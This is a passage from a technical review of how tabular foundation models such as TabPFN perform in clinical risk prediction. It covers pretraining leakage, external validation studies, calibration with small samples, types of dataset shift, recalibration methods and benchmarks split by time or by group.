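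The last problem is leakage from pretraining. Many public clinical tables have circulated for decades, so a model may have been pretrained on the data used to test it. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues checked their 94 tasks against the training data of the networks pretrained on real tables and found shared sources in 15.

| Network | Tasks with shared sources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| iLTM | 11 | Pima diabetes, Wisconsin breast cancer, heart disease |
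| HyperFast | 6 | Blood transfusion, liver patients |
| TabDPT | 1 | Diabetes in American hospitals |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 1 | Cardiovascular disease |

They counted a source as shared even if the columns or the outcome differed, so a shared source does not always mean that a network was trained on the test outcomes. TabICLv2 and the standard TabPFN-2.5 were trained only on artificial tables, so they cannot have memorised any patient's data. Their developers may still have chosen among candidate versions by their scores on well-known public tables, which would favour those tables, though less than training on them would.

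A model's name does not always show whether it was trained only on artificial data or also on real data. According to Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues, the TabPFN-2.5 classification file labelled "default" had extra training on real data, while the file they used for the purely artificial version is labelled "default-2". A paper that reports only "TabPFN-2.5 with default settings" therefore does not show whether its test patients could have been in the pretraining data. Unreleased hospital records avoid this problem, which is one advantage of Wu and colleagues' data over the public registries.

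## Tests in other hospitals and later patients

A random split of one hospital's records cannot show whether a model works for next year's patients or in another hospital. Several teams have tested TabPFN models on such patients. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a form of asthma whose only or main symptom is a cough. Confirming the diagnosis takes lung function tests that many primary care clinics lack, so they used 54 routine blood measurements instead. They gave TabPFN data from 428 patients at one university hospital in Wuhan as context, calculated risks for four groups, and trained XGBoost on the same 428 patients for comparison.

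| Patients | Number (with asthma) | AUC of TabPFN | AUC of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 428 (208) | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Internal test, same hospital and years | 105 (50) | 0.964 | 0.890 |
| Later patients, same hospital | 59 (27) | 0.925 | 0.846 |
| Patients of another Wuhan hospital | 78 (35) | 0.858 | 0.912 |

### Why the AUC on training patients means little

The context included the 428 training patients and their outcomes. Current versions of TabPFN compute a risk as a weighted share of events among the context patients. Suppose a patient's own row gets 30% of the weight, because no other row matches it as closely, and the other patients, 48% of whom have asthma, share the remaining 70% equally. A patient with asthma then gets a risk of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.48, or 64%, and a patient without it gets 0.70 × 0.48, or 34%. Every patient with asthma ranks above every patient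 without it, so the AUC is a perfect 1, even if the blood values have nothing to do with asthma.

XGBoost's 0.999 has a similar explanation, since boosted trees can fit their training outcomes almost exactly. The internal test gives the first informative figure for either method.

Some studies also cite calibration measured on the training patients as evidence. *A TabPFN-based prediction system for refractive error and dry eye comorbidity* reports an AUC of 0.997 on its training set and presents a Hosmer–Lemeshow test on the same patients (p = 0.892) as a sign of good fit. On the internal test set, the AUC was still 0.987, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.828.

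The same problem can also distort the predicted risks themselves. Yang and colleagues adjusted TabPFN's output with isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with the event rate observed at that level, but never gives a higher prediction a lower rate. They fitted this correction on the training set. If those patients were already in the context when TabPFN predicted their risks, nearly everyone above some predicted risk would have had asthma and nearly everyone below it would not. The correction would then push new patients' risks towards 0% and 100%. Fitting it on patients held out of the context avoids this.

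### How much of the fall is real

TabPFN's AUC fell by 0.106 between the internal test and the second hospital. Based on the published intervals (0.931 to 0.992 and 0.763 to 0.943), the true fall was probably between 0.01 and 0.20, so some loss is likely but its size is very uncertain. The smaller difference between the later patients and the second hospital could easily be due to chance.

XGBoost's AUC rose at the second hospital and overtook TabPFN's, so TabPFN's clear lead at the first hospital did not predict which method would do better at the second. At a cut-off of 50%, TabPFN found 25 of the 35 asthma cases there and raised 6 false alarms among the 43 other patients. XGBoost found 32 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Many doctors would prefer XGBoost's result for a screening test that is followed by a harmless lung function test. However, the comparison at this cut-off is not quite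 fair because only TabPFN's risks had received the isotonic correction, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

One possible reason for TabPFN's fall is its reliance on serum sodium, its most important predictor. Predicted risk rose above about 141 mmol/L, which is near the top of the normal range. A small systematic difference between two laboratories' analysers could therefore move many patients across that level. This is a guess, but a hospital could check it by comparing the two laboratories' sodium distributions.

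The second hospital was also similar to the first. Both belong to Wuhan University, and the study included only patients who had completed lung function tests. The controls all had a definite other cause for their cough, which leaves out the unclear cases that make diagnosis hard. About 45% of the external patients had cough variant asthma, compared with 25% to 42% of people with chronic cough worldwide. The model is meant for primary care, where these conditions may not hold. Primary care clinics also do not routinely run the clotting tests included in the model's 54 measurements. A version without these tests detected 88.6% of cases at the second hospital, but its specificity was 55.8%, so nearly half of the patients without asthma would be sent for further tests.

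### What 78 patients can show

Finding 25 of 35 cases gives a sensitivity of 71.4%, with a standard error of

√(0.714 × 0.286 / 35) = 0.076

The 95% interval therefore extends about 15 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the bootstrap interval in the paper is 54.8% to 86.2%. At the lower end the model would miss nearly half of all cases, and at the upper end it would miss one in seven. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 314 cases, or about 700 patients at this event rate.

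Assessing calibration requires even more patients. The observed event rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a model whose average predicted risk was 35% or 55% would be compatible with these data. Dividing the 78 patients into ten risk groups would leave about eight in each, and if half the patients in a group of eight had the event, the margin would be about 35 points. The calibration slope is also imprecise in small samples. Van Calster and colleagues found a standard error of 0.27 with 100 patients, which gives a margin of more than 0.5 on either side, wide enough to include both severe overfitting and no overfitting.

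The guidance quoted earlier recommends at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without to estimate the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a calibration curve. Yang and colleagues had 35 and 43. They did not calculate a sample size, because they included every eligible patient within a fixed recruitment period. They published calibration curves but no intercept or slope, and described the agreement for TabPFN as generally good. With so few patients, even a model with serious errors would probably have produced curves that looked acceptable.

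### Rebalancing in a study of brain haemorrhage

Doctors can treat some strokes by removing the clot from the brain artery with a catheter, but a few patients then bleed into the brain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, used TabPFN to predict these haemorrhages at two Chinese stroke centres. The model's context held 528 patients from the first centre, 48 of whom had a haemorrhage, and the external test set held 261 patients from the second, 20 of whom had one. The researchers ran TabPFN with and without its option to rebalance the two outcomes. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

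| External patients | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Haemorrhages flagged, of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms, of 241 | 12 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who bled | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Rebalancing barely changed the AUC, as expected, but at an event rate of 9% it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about ten. If the cut-off was 50% both times, the rebalanced model flagged everyone whose original predicted risk exceeded about 9%, and lowering the original model's cut-off to that level would have flagged the same patients.

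The longer list contains three more haemorrhages and 28 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each extra haemorrhage. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts that rate, so the longer list is not necessarily worse. The problem is the displayed risks, because a patient with a 9% chance of bleeding appears to have a 50% chance. Li and colleagues suggest that doctors might delay aspirin or clopidogrel by a day or two in high-risk patients. They warn that overestimated risks could lead doctors to delay the drugs in patients who would do better without the delay, and rebalancing produces such overestimates.

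The high AUC comes more from the predictors than from TabPFN. A logistic regression on the same variables had an external AUC of 0.949, whereas three older risk scores had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. The new models used two angiogram signs that the older scores lack and that are visible as soon as the artery is open. A hospital could get most of the benefit by adding those signs to a regression.

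The external test had only 20 events, so it provides little evidence about calibration. Even the sensitivity without rebalancing, 75%, has an interval from about 51% to 91%. Li and colleagues reasonably call their calibration curves unstable and advise doctors to treat the exact probabilities with caution.

### Kidney injury: many patients after heavy filtering

A large validation set makes estimates more precise, but readers still need to know how the researchers chose the patients. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, predicted acute kidney injury during a hospital stay from data recorded in the 24 hours before admission. They had 44,324 patients from a Chinese hospital and placed 10,000 in the context, the limit for their version of TabPFN. The AUC was 0.975 on the training set, 0.953 on the internal test set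 and 0.859 in MIMIC-IV, a public American database with many intensive-care patients.

The fall from 0.953 is hard to interpret because both the patients and the model changed. MIMIC-IV lacked some of the predictors, so the researchers built a second model from the variables that both databases had and tested that one on the new patients. Part of the fall may therefore come from the missing variables. A hospital that installed the full model could not count this test as its external validation.

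The external test also excluded patients with more than four missing predictors, which cut the set from 40,960 to 3,850. Patients with complete laboratory results tend to be sicker, and the filter raised the share with kidney injury from 27% to 51%. The strictest filter gave the highest AUC, although the differences were small. A hospital would also need risk estimates for the about 37,000 patients who were excluded.

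In the development data, only 11.7% of patients had kidney injury. If the predictors explained none of the difference between 11.7% and 51%, the calibration intercept would be

ln(0.51/0.49) − ln(0.117/0.883) ≈ 2.1

and a patient given a risk of 12% would really have a risk of about 51%. If they explained all of it, the intercept would be 0. Which of these is closer to the truth matters more to a doctor than the AUC. Xu and colleagues describe a slope close to 1 and an intercept near 0 for the internal test, but for MIMIC-IV they say only that agreement was reasonable. With nearly 2,000 events, they had enough data to estimate both numbers well.

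### Lung tumours: visible miscalibration and a backwards ranking

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model*, predicted survival after surgery for a rare group of lung tumours. They developed models on 374 patients from one Beijing hospital, about 299 of whom were in TabPFN's context, and tested the models on 449 patients from another hospital. For death within three years, TabPFN's AUC fell from 0.880 at the first hospital to 0.779 at the second, and logistic regression's fell from 0.864 to 0.760.

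The two groups of patients were very different. Small-cell lung cancer, one of the most aggressive types, made up 40% of tumours at the first hospital and 3% at the second. At the first hospital, 64% of patients had chemotherapy after surgery, compared with 33% at the second. About 34% of the internal test patients died within three years, compared with 21% of the external ones.

Calibration was acceptable in the internal test but clearly poor at the second hospital. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the external group was larger. A larger sample doesn't make calibration worse, but it does make errors easier to see. The internal test had only 75 patients, so some of the same errors could have gone unnoticed there. Liu and colleagues propose thresholds such as a 30% risk for considering chemotherapy, but predicted risks of 30% were not reliable at the second hospital. They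 accept that the model may need local recalibration before use.

For death at any time during follow-up, one of their eight outcomes, TabPFN's external AUC was 0.356 (interval 0.305 to 0.408), and the other two methods also scored below 0.5. Patients with higher predicted risks were therefore less likely to have died. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in length of follow-up between the hospitals. Those differences could explain a weak AUC, but they do not easily explain a clearly reversed ranking.

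A label coded in opposite directions at the two hospitals would produce this pattern, and other figures in the paper also suggest reversed coding. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 51 of the 75 internal test patients were counted as dead, but only 31 as having had a recurrence or died. These counts cannot both be right, because the second group should include every death. At the second hospital, the model was right for only 10% of patients with low-grade tumours, who have the best prognosis. The five-year death counts do not fit a simple reversal perfectly, so the error may be something else. Whatever the cause, the internal test's AUC of 0.694 for this outcome gave little sign of a problem.

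### Oral lesions: 54 later patients

Adeoye and Su (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for predicting post-excision recurrence and malignant progression*, predicted recurrence and cancer after surgeons removed precancerous lesions from the mouth. The development data came from 312 patients at two Hong Kong hospitals. The "external" test used 54 later patients from one of the same hospitals, so it was a temporal validation. Of these 54 patients, 8 had a recurrence and 7 developed cancer, with 14 having at least one of the two.

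For recurrence, TabPFN's median AUC was 0.551 in cross-validation, hardly better than chance, and 0.791 in the later patients. A model seldom improves this much on new patients, and with eight events, luck is the most likely explanation. Selection probably also raised the second AUC. The researchers compared four methods and chose the final one by its results on these 54 patients, so those results are not an unbiased estimate of its performance. In cross-validation, the neural network TabNet had predicted recurrence best.

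The later patients also had much less time to relapse, with a median follow-up to recurrence or cancer of 34 months, compared with 96.5 months in the development data. Some patients counted as free of disease will relapse later, so a model that correctly predicted eight-year risks would appear to overestimate risk here. Adeoye and Su judged calibration by the Brier score alone, which cannot show whether a model overestimates risk.

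### The evidence side by side

By contrast, a sixth study had large numbers of both patients and events. In *Predicting persistent fever in patients with cancer receiving antibiotics*, Pucher, Kanjilal and colleagues (2026) developed models at a hospital in Essen, Germany, to predict whether a patient who still had a fever on the second day of antibiotics would have one on the third. They tested the models at a hospital in Boston.

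| Study | Development patients in the context | Validation patients (events) | AUC, internal then validation | Calibration in the validation patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, Yang and colleagues | 428 | 78 (35) | 0.964, 0.858 | Curve |
| Haemorrhage, Li and colleagues | 528 | 261 (20) | 0.948, 0.955 | Curve, Brier score |
| Kidney injury, Xu and colleagues | 10,000 | 3,850 (about 1,970) | 0.953, 0.859 | Described in words |
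| Lung tumours, death within 3 years, Liu and colleagues | About 299 | 430 (89) | 0.880, 0.779 | Curve, Brier score |
| Oral lesions, any relapse or cancer, Adeoye and Su | 312 | 54 (14) | 0.821, 0.829 | Brier score |
| Fever, Pucher and colleagues | 987 hospital stays | 7,409 stays (3,442) | 0.82, 0.78 | Curve, intercept |

Only the kidney and fever studies had at least 100 events in the validation for the outcome shown. In the fever study, TabPFN's external AUC had a narrow interval of 0.77 to 0.79. TabPFN scored slightly higher than the other machine-learning methods, which had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. It overestimated risk in Boston, as did every other method except a simple regression. Fever persisted in 54% of stays in Essen and 46.5% in Boston, which is consistent with the overestimation. This error was clear with thousands of events but would probably not have been detected with 35.

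### Why one success does not make a model valid everywhere

A related preprint tested one model in three further groups of patients and gave the intercept and slope for each. Sauer, Pucher and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of a Multimodal AI Framework*, again predicted persistent fever in cancer patients from Essen. One version of the model used TabPFN with ordinary structured data. Another added information from doctors' notes and CT scans. The supplement by Pucher, Kopp and Deep (2026) gives these results, with 95% intervals for the slopes:

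| Patients | Structured data: AUC | Intercept | Slope | With notes and scans: AUC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essen, cross-validation | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.90 (0.78–1.03) | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.98 (0.87–1.11) |
| Essen, later patients | 0.77 | −0.28 | 0.76 (0.56–0.97) | 0.82 | −0.38 | 1.00 (0.76–1.30) |
| Two regional hospitals | 0.72 | −0.44 | 0.62 (0.38–0.87) | 0.75 | −0.21 | 0.69 (0.47–0.93) |
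| MIMIC-IV intensive care | 0.75 | −0.57 | 0.84 (0.71–0.97) | 0.79 | −0.08 | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |

Among later patients in Essen, the risks predicted by the version with notes and scans had the right spread but were too high on average. In American intensive care, they were about right on average but too extreme. They were also too extreme at the regional hospitals, where the calibration slope of 0.69 means that a predicted 80% corresponds to about 72%, before any correction of the average. Testing only on later Essen patients would have missed the problem with the slope in both other settings.

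In the same study, logistic regression was also poorly calibrated at the regional hospitals, with a calibration slope of 0.42, worse than either version of TabPFN.

The AUC also depends on how much patients' risks vary, even when every predicted risk is correct. Model A in the first section's invented example correctly gave patients risks of 6% or 20% and had an AUC of 0.655. Suppose a second hospital treats only patients whose risk is 20%. Model A correctly gives them all 20%, but it cannot rank them, so its AUC is 0.5. A fall in AUC at a new hospital may therefore mean that the predictors work differently there, or only that its patients are more alike. Likewise, a high AUC at another hospital may reflect a mixture of very sick and fairly healthy patients, who are easy to tell apart.

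The haemorrhage model's AUC held up at a second centre, but this finding is specific to that centre, those years and the way the centre selected patients for the procedure. It makes success at a third centre more plausible, though the model could still predict the wrong risks there if the event rate or treatment differed. Several validations in varied hospitals are much more informative than one, because they show how much the calibration intercept and slope vary between hospitals.

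### Low Brier scores and non-significant tests

A low Brier score does not guarantee that a model is well calibrated, although several of these studies present it as a sign of good calibration. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation*, the researchers tested a random forest, not TabPFN, unchanged on 290 men from a second centre. The AUC was 0.945 and the Brier score was 0.093, less than half of what a constant prediction would score at that event rate. But the calibration slope was 2.196. Leaving aside a small error in the average, men given a 20% risk of an abnormal result had a risk of about 5%, and those given 80% had a risk of about 96%. The Brier score stayed low despite these errors because the model ranked the men so well.

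When events are rare, even a useless model gets a low Brier score. In the haemorrhage study, giving all 261 external patients the average risk of 7.7% would score 0.071, and the older TAG risk score did only slightly better, at 0.069. In the lung tumour study, Liu and colleagues report that TabPFN's external Brier scores for survival were all below 0.188. Predicting the external death rate for every patient would score about 0.16 for death within three years and about 0.07 for death within one year, so scores below 0.188 do not show that TabPFN did better than a constant prediction.

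A non-significant test of fit is even weaker evidence when the sample is small. In *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a TabPFN model that predicts the spread of lung cancer to the membranes around the brain. They concluded from a Hosmer–Lemeshow test (p = 0.907) that the model fitted the data well. The test set was a random split with 25 patients, 19 positive and 6 negative.

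If a model had given all 25 patients a risk of 60%, the expected number of positives would be 15, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The actual 19 would not differ significantly from that, although the predicted risks would be 16 percentage points too low on average. With 25 patients, rather than the 1,000 or more in Ebrahim's simulations, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can miss errors large enough to change treatment.

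The study also reports an intercept of 0.104 and a slope of 0.848 but gives no intervals, which would be very wide with only six negative patients. Its AUC is based on 19 × 6 = 114 pairs of patients. TabPFN ranked 96 of them correctly, one more than logistic regression.

In a very large sample, the test can instead give a significant result for an error that matters little. With the 7,409 stays in Boston, an error of two percentage points in the average risk would be more than three standard errors from zero, and so highly significant, though it might change few decisions. Reporting the calibration intercept and slope with confidence intervals avoids both mistakes, because the estimates show how large the error is and the intervals show how large it could be.

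The model for lung cancer spread also has a problem that calibration measures would not reveal. Every patient in the study had already been diagnosed with spread to the membranes, and "negative" meant only that the spinal fluid contained no visible cancer cells. The model therefore estimates how likely a patient with this complication is to have a positive fluid test. The researchers' online calculator instead presents the result as the chance that a lung cancer patient has the complication, although they describe the model as exploratory until others have validated it.

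## What happens when the patient population changes, and how to correct and monitor it

Calibration often failed at a second hospital in these studies, and what a hospital can do about it depends on how its patients differ.

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of patients changes, but the risk for any given set of characteristics stays the same. A hospital that opens a geriatric ward will admit older patients and see more deaths, although an 85-year-old with given laboratory results has the same risk as before. In a *label shift*, the event rate changes, but patients with the event look the same as before, and so do those without it. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of patients with a cough have flu, but the symptoms of flu are the same. In a *concept shift*, the risk for a given set of characteristics changes, for instance because a new treatment saves patients who would previously have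 died.

Model A, the invented model from the first section, correctly gave 500 patients a risk of 6% and another 500 a risk of 20%. The table shows what happens if it keeps giving those two risks after each kind of change.

| Change | Patients in the two groups | Actual risks | Event rate | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 and 500 | 6% and 20% | 13% | 13% |
| More high-risk patients (covariate shift) | 200 and 800 | 6% and 20% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
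| Disease twice as common (label shift) | 460 and 540 | 13% and 37% | 26% | 13.6% |
| New treatment halves the higher risk (concept shift) | 500 and 500 | 6% and 10% | 8% | 13% |

The covariate shift does no harm here because model A is right about both groups, but it can harm a model that is right only on average. The model in the earlier example, which gives 20% to two equally large groups with real risks of 10% and 30%, stays calibrated only until the mix changes. Once the second group makes up three quarters of these patients, 25% of the combined group have the event, but the model still predicts 20%. In addition, when new patients are unlike any in a pretrained network's context, its prediction depends mostly on the developers' prior.

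The label shift makes every prediction too low by the same amount in log-odds. By Bayes' theorem, a patient's odds of the event are the population's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the patient's characteristics. The shift doesn't change that factor, so everyone's odds are multiplied by (0.26/0.74) / (0.13/0.87) = 2.35, and adding ln 2.35 = 0.85 to each patient's log-odds fully corrects the predictions.

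No single constant can correct the model's predictions after the concept shift, because only one group's risk has changed. The mix of patient characteristics is the same as before, so the problem can be detected only from patients' outcomes.

### Two populations with different event rates

After his simulations, Ebrahim ran tests on four public data sets, one of which provided two outcomes. He drew 100 development samples at each size from 200 to 3,000 patients and tested every model on patients from a different population.

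| Data | Outcome | Development patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Stroke Trial | Death within 14 days | United Kingdom | All other countries |
| International Stroke Trial | Death or dependency at six months | United Kingdom (80% had the event) | All other countries (55%) |
| CRASH-2, a trial in bleeding trauma patients | Death in hospital within 28 days | 196 hospitals | 74 other hospitals |
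| Sepsis records | Death during the admission | Admissions that do not meet the current definition of sepsis (4.9%) | Admissions that meet it (19%) |
| PhysioNet 2012, intensive care | Death in hospital | Two of the three published sets | The third set |

He labels these results exploratory because he had to depart from his registered protocol in several places. For example, he had planned to split the trauma patients by date, but the released file contains no dates.

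Where the event rate stayed about the same, the results resembled the simulation results. For death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's ICI was 0.024 lower than FLIC's with 200 development patients, but only 0.0005 lower with 3,000. In the trauma data, all the models gave risks that were too extreme even with 3,000 patients, with median slopes from 0.70 to 0.85.

Where the event rate changed, every model was badly miscalibrated at every sample size. The median calibration intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5 for death or dependency after a stroke, and between +1.2 and +1.5 for sepsis. The ICI was 0.20 to 0.22 in the stroke data, where the event rate changed by 25 percentage points, and 0.12 to 0.14 in the sepsis data, where it changed by 14. These errors are almost as large as the changes themselves, so the models had in effect carried the old event rate over to the new patients.

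Pretraining could hardly have prevented this, because the predictors contained little information about the change in event rate. The only predictors in the sepsis data were age, sex and the number of earlier septic episodes, none of which shows how ill a patient is on arrival. With just these three columns, the change appears as a concept shift, since a 70-year-old man with a first episode now has a much higher risk. If the table had included blood pressure and organ function, much of the change might have been a covariate shift, which a good model can handle.

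TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 did slightly worse than FLIC on both shifted outcomes, with an ICI higher by at most 0.006 for TabPFN-3.5 and by 0.009 to 0.024 for TabICLv2. TabICLv2's larger gap is probably due to its default temperature of 0.9, which moves a risk of 80% up to 82% and a risk of 4.9% down to 3.6%, both further from the new event rate. Ebrahim did not run the real data at other temperatures, so this explanation is an inference.

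### The arithmetic of a correction

The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and those of 55% are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. They differ by 1.19, so a shift of −1.19 turns a predicted 80% into 55%. It also turns 95% into 85% and 50% into 23%. For the sepsis patients, the same calculation gives a shift of +1.52.

Whether −1.19 is the right constant for a whole population depends on why the event rate fell. Suppose half the old patients had a risk of 65% and half a risk of 95%, for an average of 80%. The shift lowers these risks to 36% and 85%. After a pure label shift, both figures are correct, and the average is 55% because only 38% of the new patients belong to the high-risk group. But if the two groups are still equally large and all patients fare better, the corrected risks average 61%, which is too high, and the constant has to be about −1.5. This may be one reason some of the measured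 intercepts were larger than the event rates alone would suggest. A hospital should therefore estimate the constant from its own patients' predicted risks and outcomes instead of computing it from two event rates.

Ebrahim compared three ways of doing this. *Intercept recalibration* estimates one number, a:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

*Logistic recalibration* also estimates a slope b, and so can correct risks that are too extreme or too close to the average:

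logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

*Isotonic regression*, which Yang and colleagues used in the asthma study, fits a staircase that can follow any rising curve.

The table gives some of his results. The real-data rows show the result for logistic recalibration and the range of results across FLIC and the three foundation models. In the simulation rows, the local patients came from the same population as the development patients, and the ICI measures how far the predicted risks are from the true risks.

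| Model and population | Local patients | ICI before | ICI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, event rate from 80% to 55% | 500 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Sepsis, event rate from 4.9% to 19% | 500 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |
| Simulation, FLIC built on 200 patients, event rate 3% | 500 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Simulation, TabPFN-3.5 with 500 patients in the context, event rate 10% | 100 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

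So recalibrating on 500 local patients removed about nine tenths of the error in the stroke data and roughly three quarters or more in the sepsis data. In the simulations, logistic recalibration on 500 patients also made each foundation model equivalent to FLIC in every scenario where it ran. A hospital that plans to recalibrate on about that many patients anyway has little reason to choose between these models based on calibration.

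### Why a small correction can do harm

A correction estimated from few patients contains chance error of its own. With m local patients and an event rate π, the standard error of the constant a is roughly

1 / √(m × π(1 − π))

With 100 patients and an event rate of 10%, this standard error is 0.33, enough to turn a correct risk of 10% into 7.4% or 13.4%. TabPFN-3.5's predictions in the last row of the table were off by 1.5 percentage points on average before correction, so a correction with a typical error of about three points made them worse. With 500 patients, the standard error falls to 0.15, or a little over one point, which is close to the predictions' original error. Consistent with this, in Ebrahim's simulations with 500 development patients, recalibrating on another 500 changed little, while every recalibration method fitted to 100 patients made calibration worse.

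The same reasoning explains why recalibration harmed models built on many patients from the target population. With 3,000 development patients, logistic recalibration on 500 local patients raised the true ICI of TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and FLIC by 0.004 to 0.011. TabPFN-3.5 started at about 0.007 at a 10% event rate, so its error could more than double. The ICI of TabICLv2 rose less, by at most 0.005, probably because recalibration also undid its temperature setting.

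A small local sample is more useful after a large shift. A sample of 100 stroke patients estimates an event rate of 55% to within about five points (one standard error), which is crude but much better than an error of 20 points. In the shifted real data, 100 local patients did help, though less than 500 did.

Isotonic regression performed worst of the three methods in the simulations, with both 100 and 500 local patients. It fits a step function with many steps, each estimated from only a few patients, so it picks up chance patterns that a two-parameter correction is too simple to fit.

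Ebrahim advises hospitals with few development patients, or with a population that differs from the development sample, to use logistic recalibration fitted to at least 500 local patients. A hospital with a large development sample from its own population should leave the predictions as they are. For a rare outcome, 500 patients may be too few. At an event rate of 3%, about 15 of them would have the event, and a hospital would need about 1,550 patients to estimate the constant as precisely as it could with 500 patients at an event rate of 10%.

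Recalibration also leaves some errors uncorrected. Intercept and logistic recalibration treat all patients with the same predicted risk alike, so they cannot correct a change in risk that affects only some subgroups. After logistic recalibration on the real data, the EDGE test still rejected the predictions in 37% to 100% of samples, depending on the outcome. With large test sets, a rejection can reflect a small error, and two percentage points on a risk of 55% will seldom change a decision. But the sepsis predictions were still off by about three percentage points at an event rate of 19%, which could matter to a doctor who uses a decision threshold near that rate.

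### Putting local patients into the context

With a tabular foundation model, the hospital can instead replace the old context with its own patients, without retraining. The network then infers both the event rate and the relation between predictors and outcome from those patients' data. Ebrahim did not test this, but his simulations allow a rough comparison of the results from using 500 local patients in each role.

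TabPFN-3.5 had a true ICI of 0.015 with 500 patients from the target population in its context, at an event rate of 10%. If a hospital instead keeps 3,000 earlier patients in the context and uses the 500 for logistic recalibration, the ICI is between 0.011 and 0.018. This range should also hold after a shift that only makes the intercept and slope wrong, because logistic recalibration cancels such errors. Calibration is therefore not a strong reason to prefer either approach.

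Whether to keep the old hospital's patients as context and recalibrate, or switch to a local context, depends on which ranks patients better. If the predictors work the same way in both hospitals, the network can learn more about them from 3,000 old patients than from 500 local ones. If a treatment or laboratory method has changed, the old patients are misleading, and the network can learn the new relation between predictors and outcome only from a local context. Rare outcomes favour recalibration, because 15 events may be enough to move the average risk in the right direction but not to learn how twenty predictors work.

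Adding the local patients to the old context is risky. Suppose 3,000 stroke patients with an event rate of 80% share a context with 500 local patients whose rate is 55%. The combined rate is 76%, and if nothing in the table distinguishes the two populations, predictions for the local patients will still be about 21 percentage points too high. A column that names the hospital may let the network separate them. There is some evidence about how such a column affects overall performance, but how well current models use it for calibration is an open question.

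When the hospital gives the network a new context, it also has to set aside new patients for checking calibration, because it cannot use the 500 whose outcomes the network has been given.

### Benchmarks that split by time or by group

Most benchmarks split their tables into training and test sets at random. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues introduced BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets selected by hand from 1,128 candidates. They split 103 at random and the other 39 by time or by group. A split by time amounts to temporal validation. A split by group keeps all rows from one source together, so it can test a model on a hospital absent from its training data.

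Each split was chosen to match how people would use the model. With the same data, a model that reviews old cases can be trained and tested on a random split, but a model that predicts next year's cases needs a split by time. The choice can change which model looks best. On two grouped data sets, the rank correlations between model rankings under the correct split and a random one were 0.49 and 0.60, so about a quarter and a fifth of model pairs, respectively, switched order.

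The three foundation models in the main comparison (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) did best on small, randomly split tables, while tuned neural networks and boosted trees did better on data split by group or time. Purucker and colleagues then added TabPFN-3 and tested which features of a data set explained the best foundation model's rank. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and being split by group had a significant effect. Splitting by time had no significant effect of its own, because the data sets split this way also tend to be large. Of these, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest.

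This suggests that, for a hospital with a few thousand past patients, these models are likely to perform worse at a new site than in a new year. The finding is more credible because several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped develop TabPFN or TabICLv2, and had no commercial reason to publish it.

Prior Labs has since reported that TabPFN-3.5, whose training included artificial grouped tables, ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped and temporal data sets, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks when large tables are excluded.

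Part of that result comes from a change in procedure. BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group when outcomes vary within groups, and Prior Labs put it back for its own models. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, this raised TabPFN-3.5's Elo rating from 1240 to 1288, which moved it from sixth to first because the leading entries are close together. Prior Labs tried the same change on the default versions of competing models, but not on the tuned versions used in the ranking. *Seldon TFM family*, by contrast, describes a network with no provision for groups or time. It ranks second on the 103 randomly split data sets and fourth on all 142.

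BeyondArena scores binary outcomes by AUC, which does not measure whether predicted risks remain accurate in a new group. Its one check of recalibration used outcomes with more than two classes. Recalibration improved most models but made TabPFN-2.6 worse, much as it harmed the well-calibrated models in Ebrahim's simulations.

### Training a network to expect drift

Developers can also try to train the network to handle change. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a version of TabPFN, *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, on artificial tables whose causal relationships change over time. One random causal model generates the rows, and a second determines how the first model's parameters drift. After this training, the network should be able to detect a trend in its context and continue it.

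Nguyen and colleagues compared this version with the standard one on 15 shifted data sets. On the shifted data, its accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower on average, and 2.2 points lower on the eight data sets where the shift seriously harmed the standard model. For heart patients from a different hospital, its accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 66.8% for standard TabPFN.

The test was hard for a network designed for gradual change because most of the shifts were jumps from one population to another, such as from photographs to sketches, so the context contained no trend to extrapolate. The drift version was also about one point less accurate on data with no shift, perhaps because it derives from an older TabPFN, so much of its deficit may be unrelated to drift. Even so, a hospital seldom knows in advance whether its next change will be gradual or abrupt, and the comparison gives no reason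 to rely on drift training for abrupt changes.

### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

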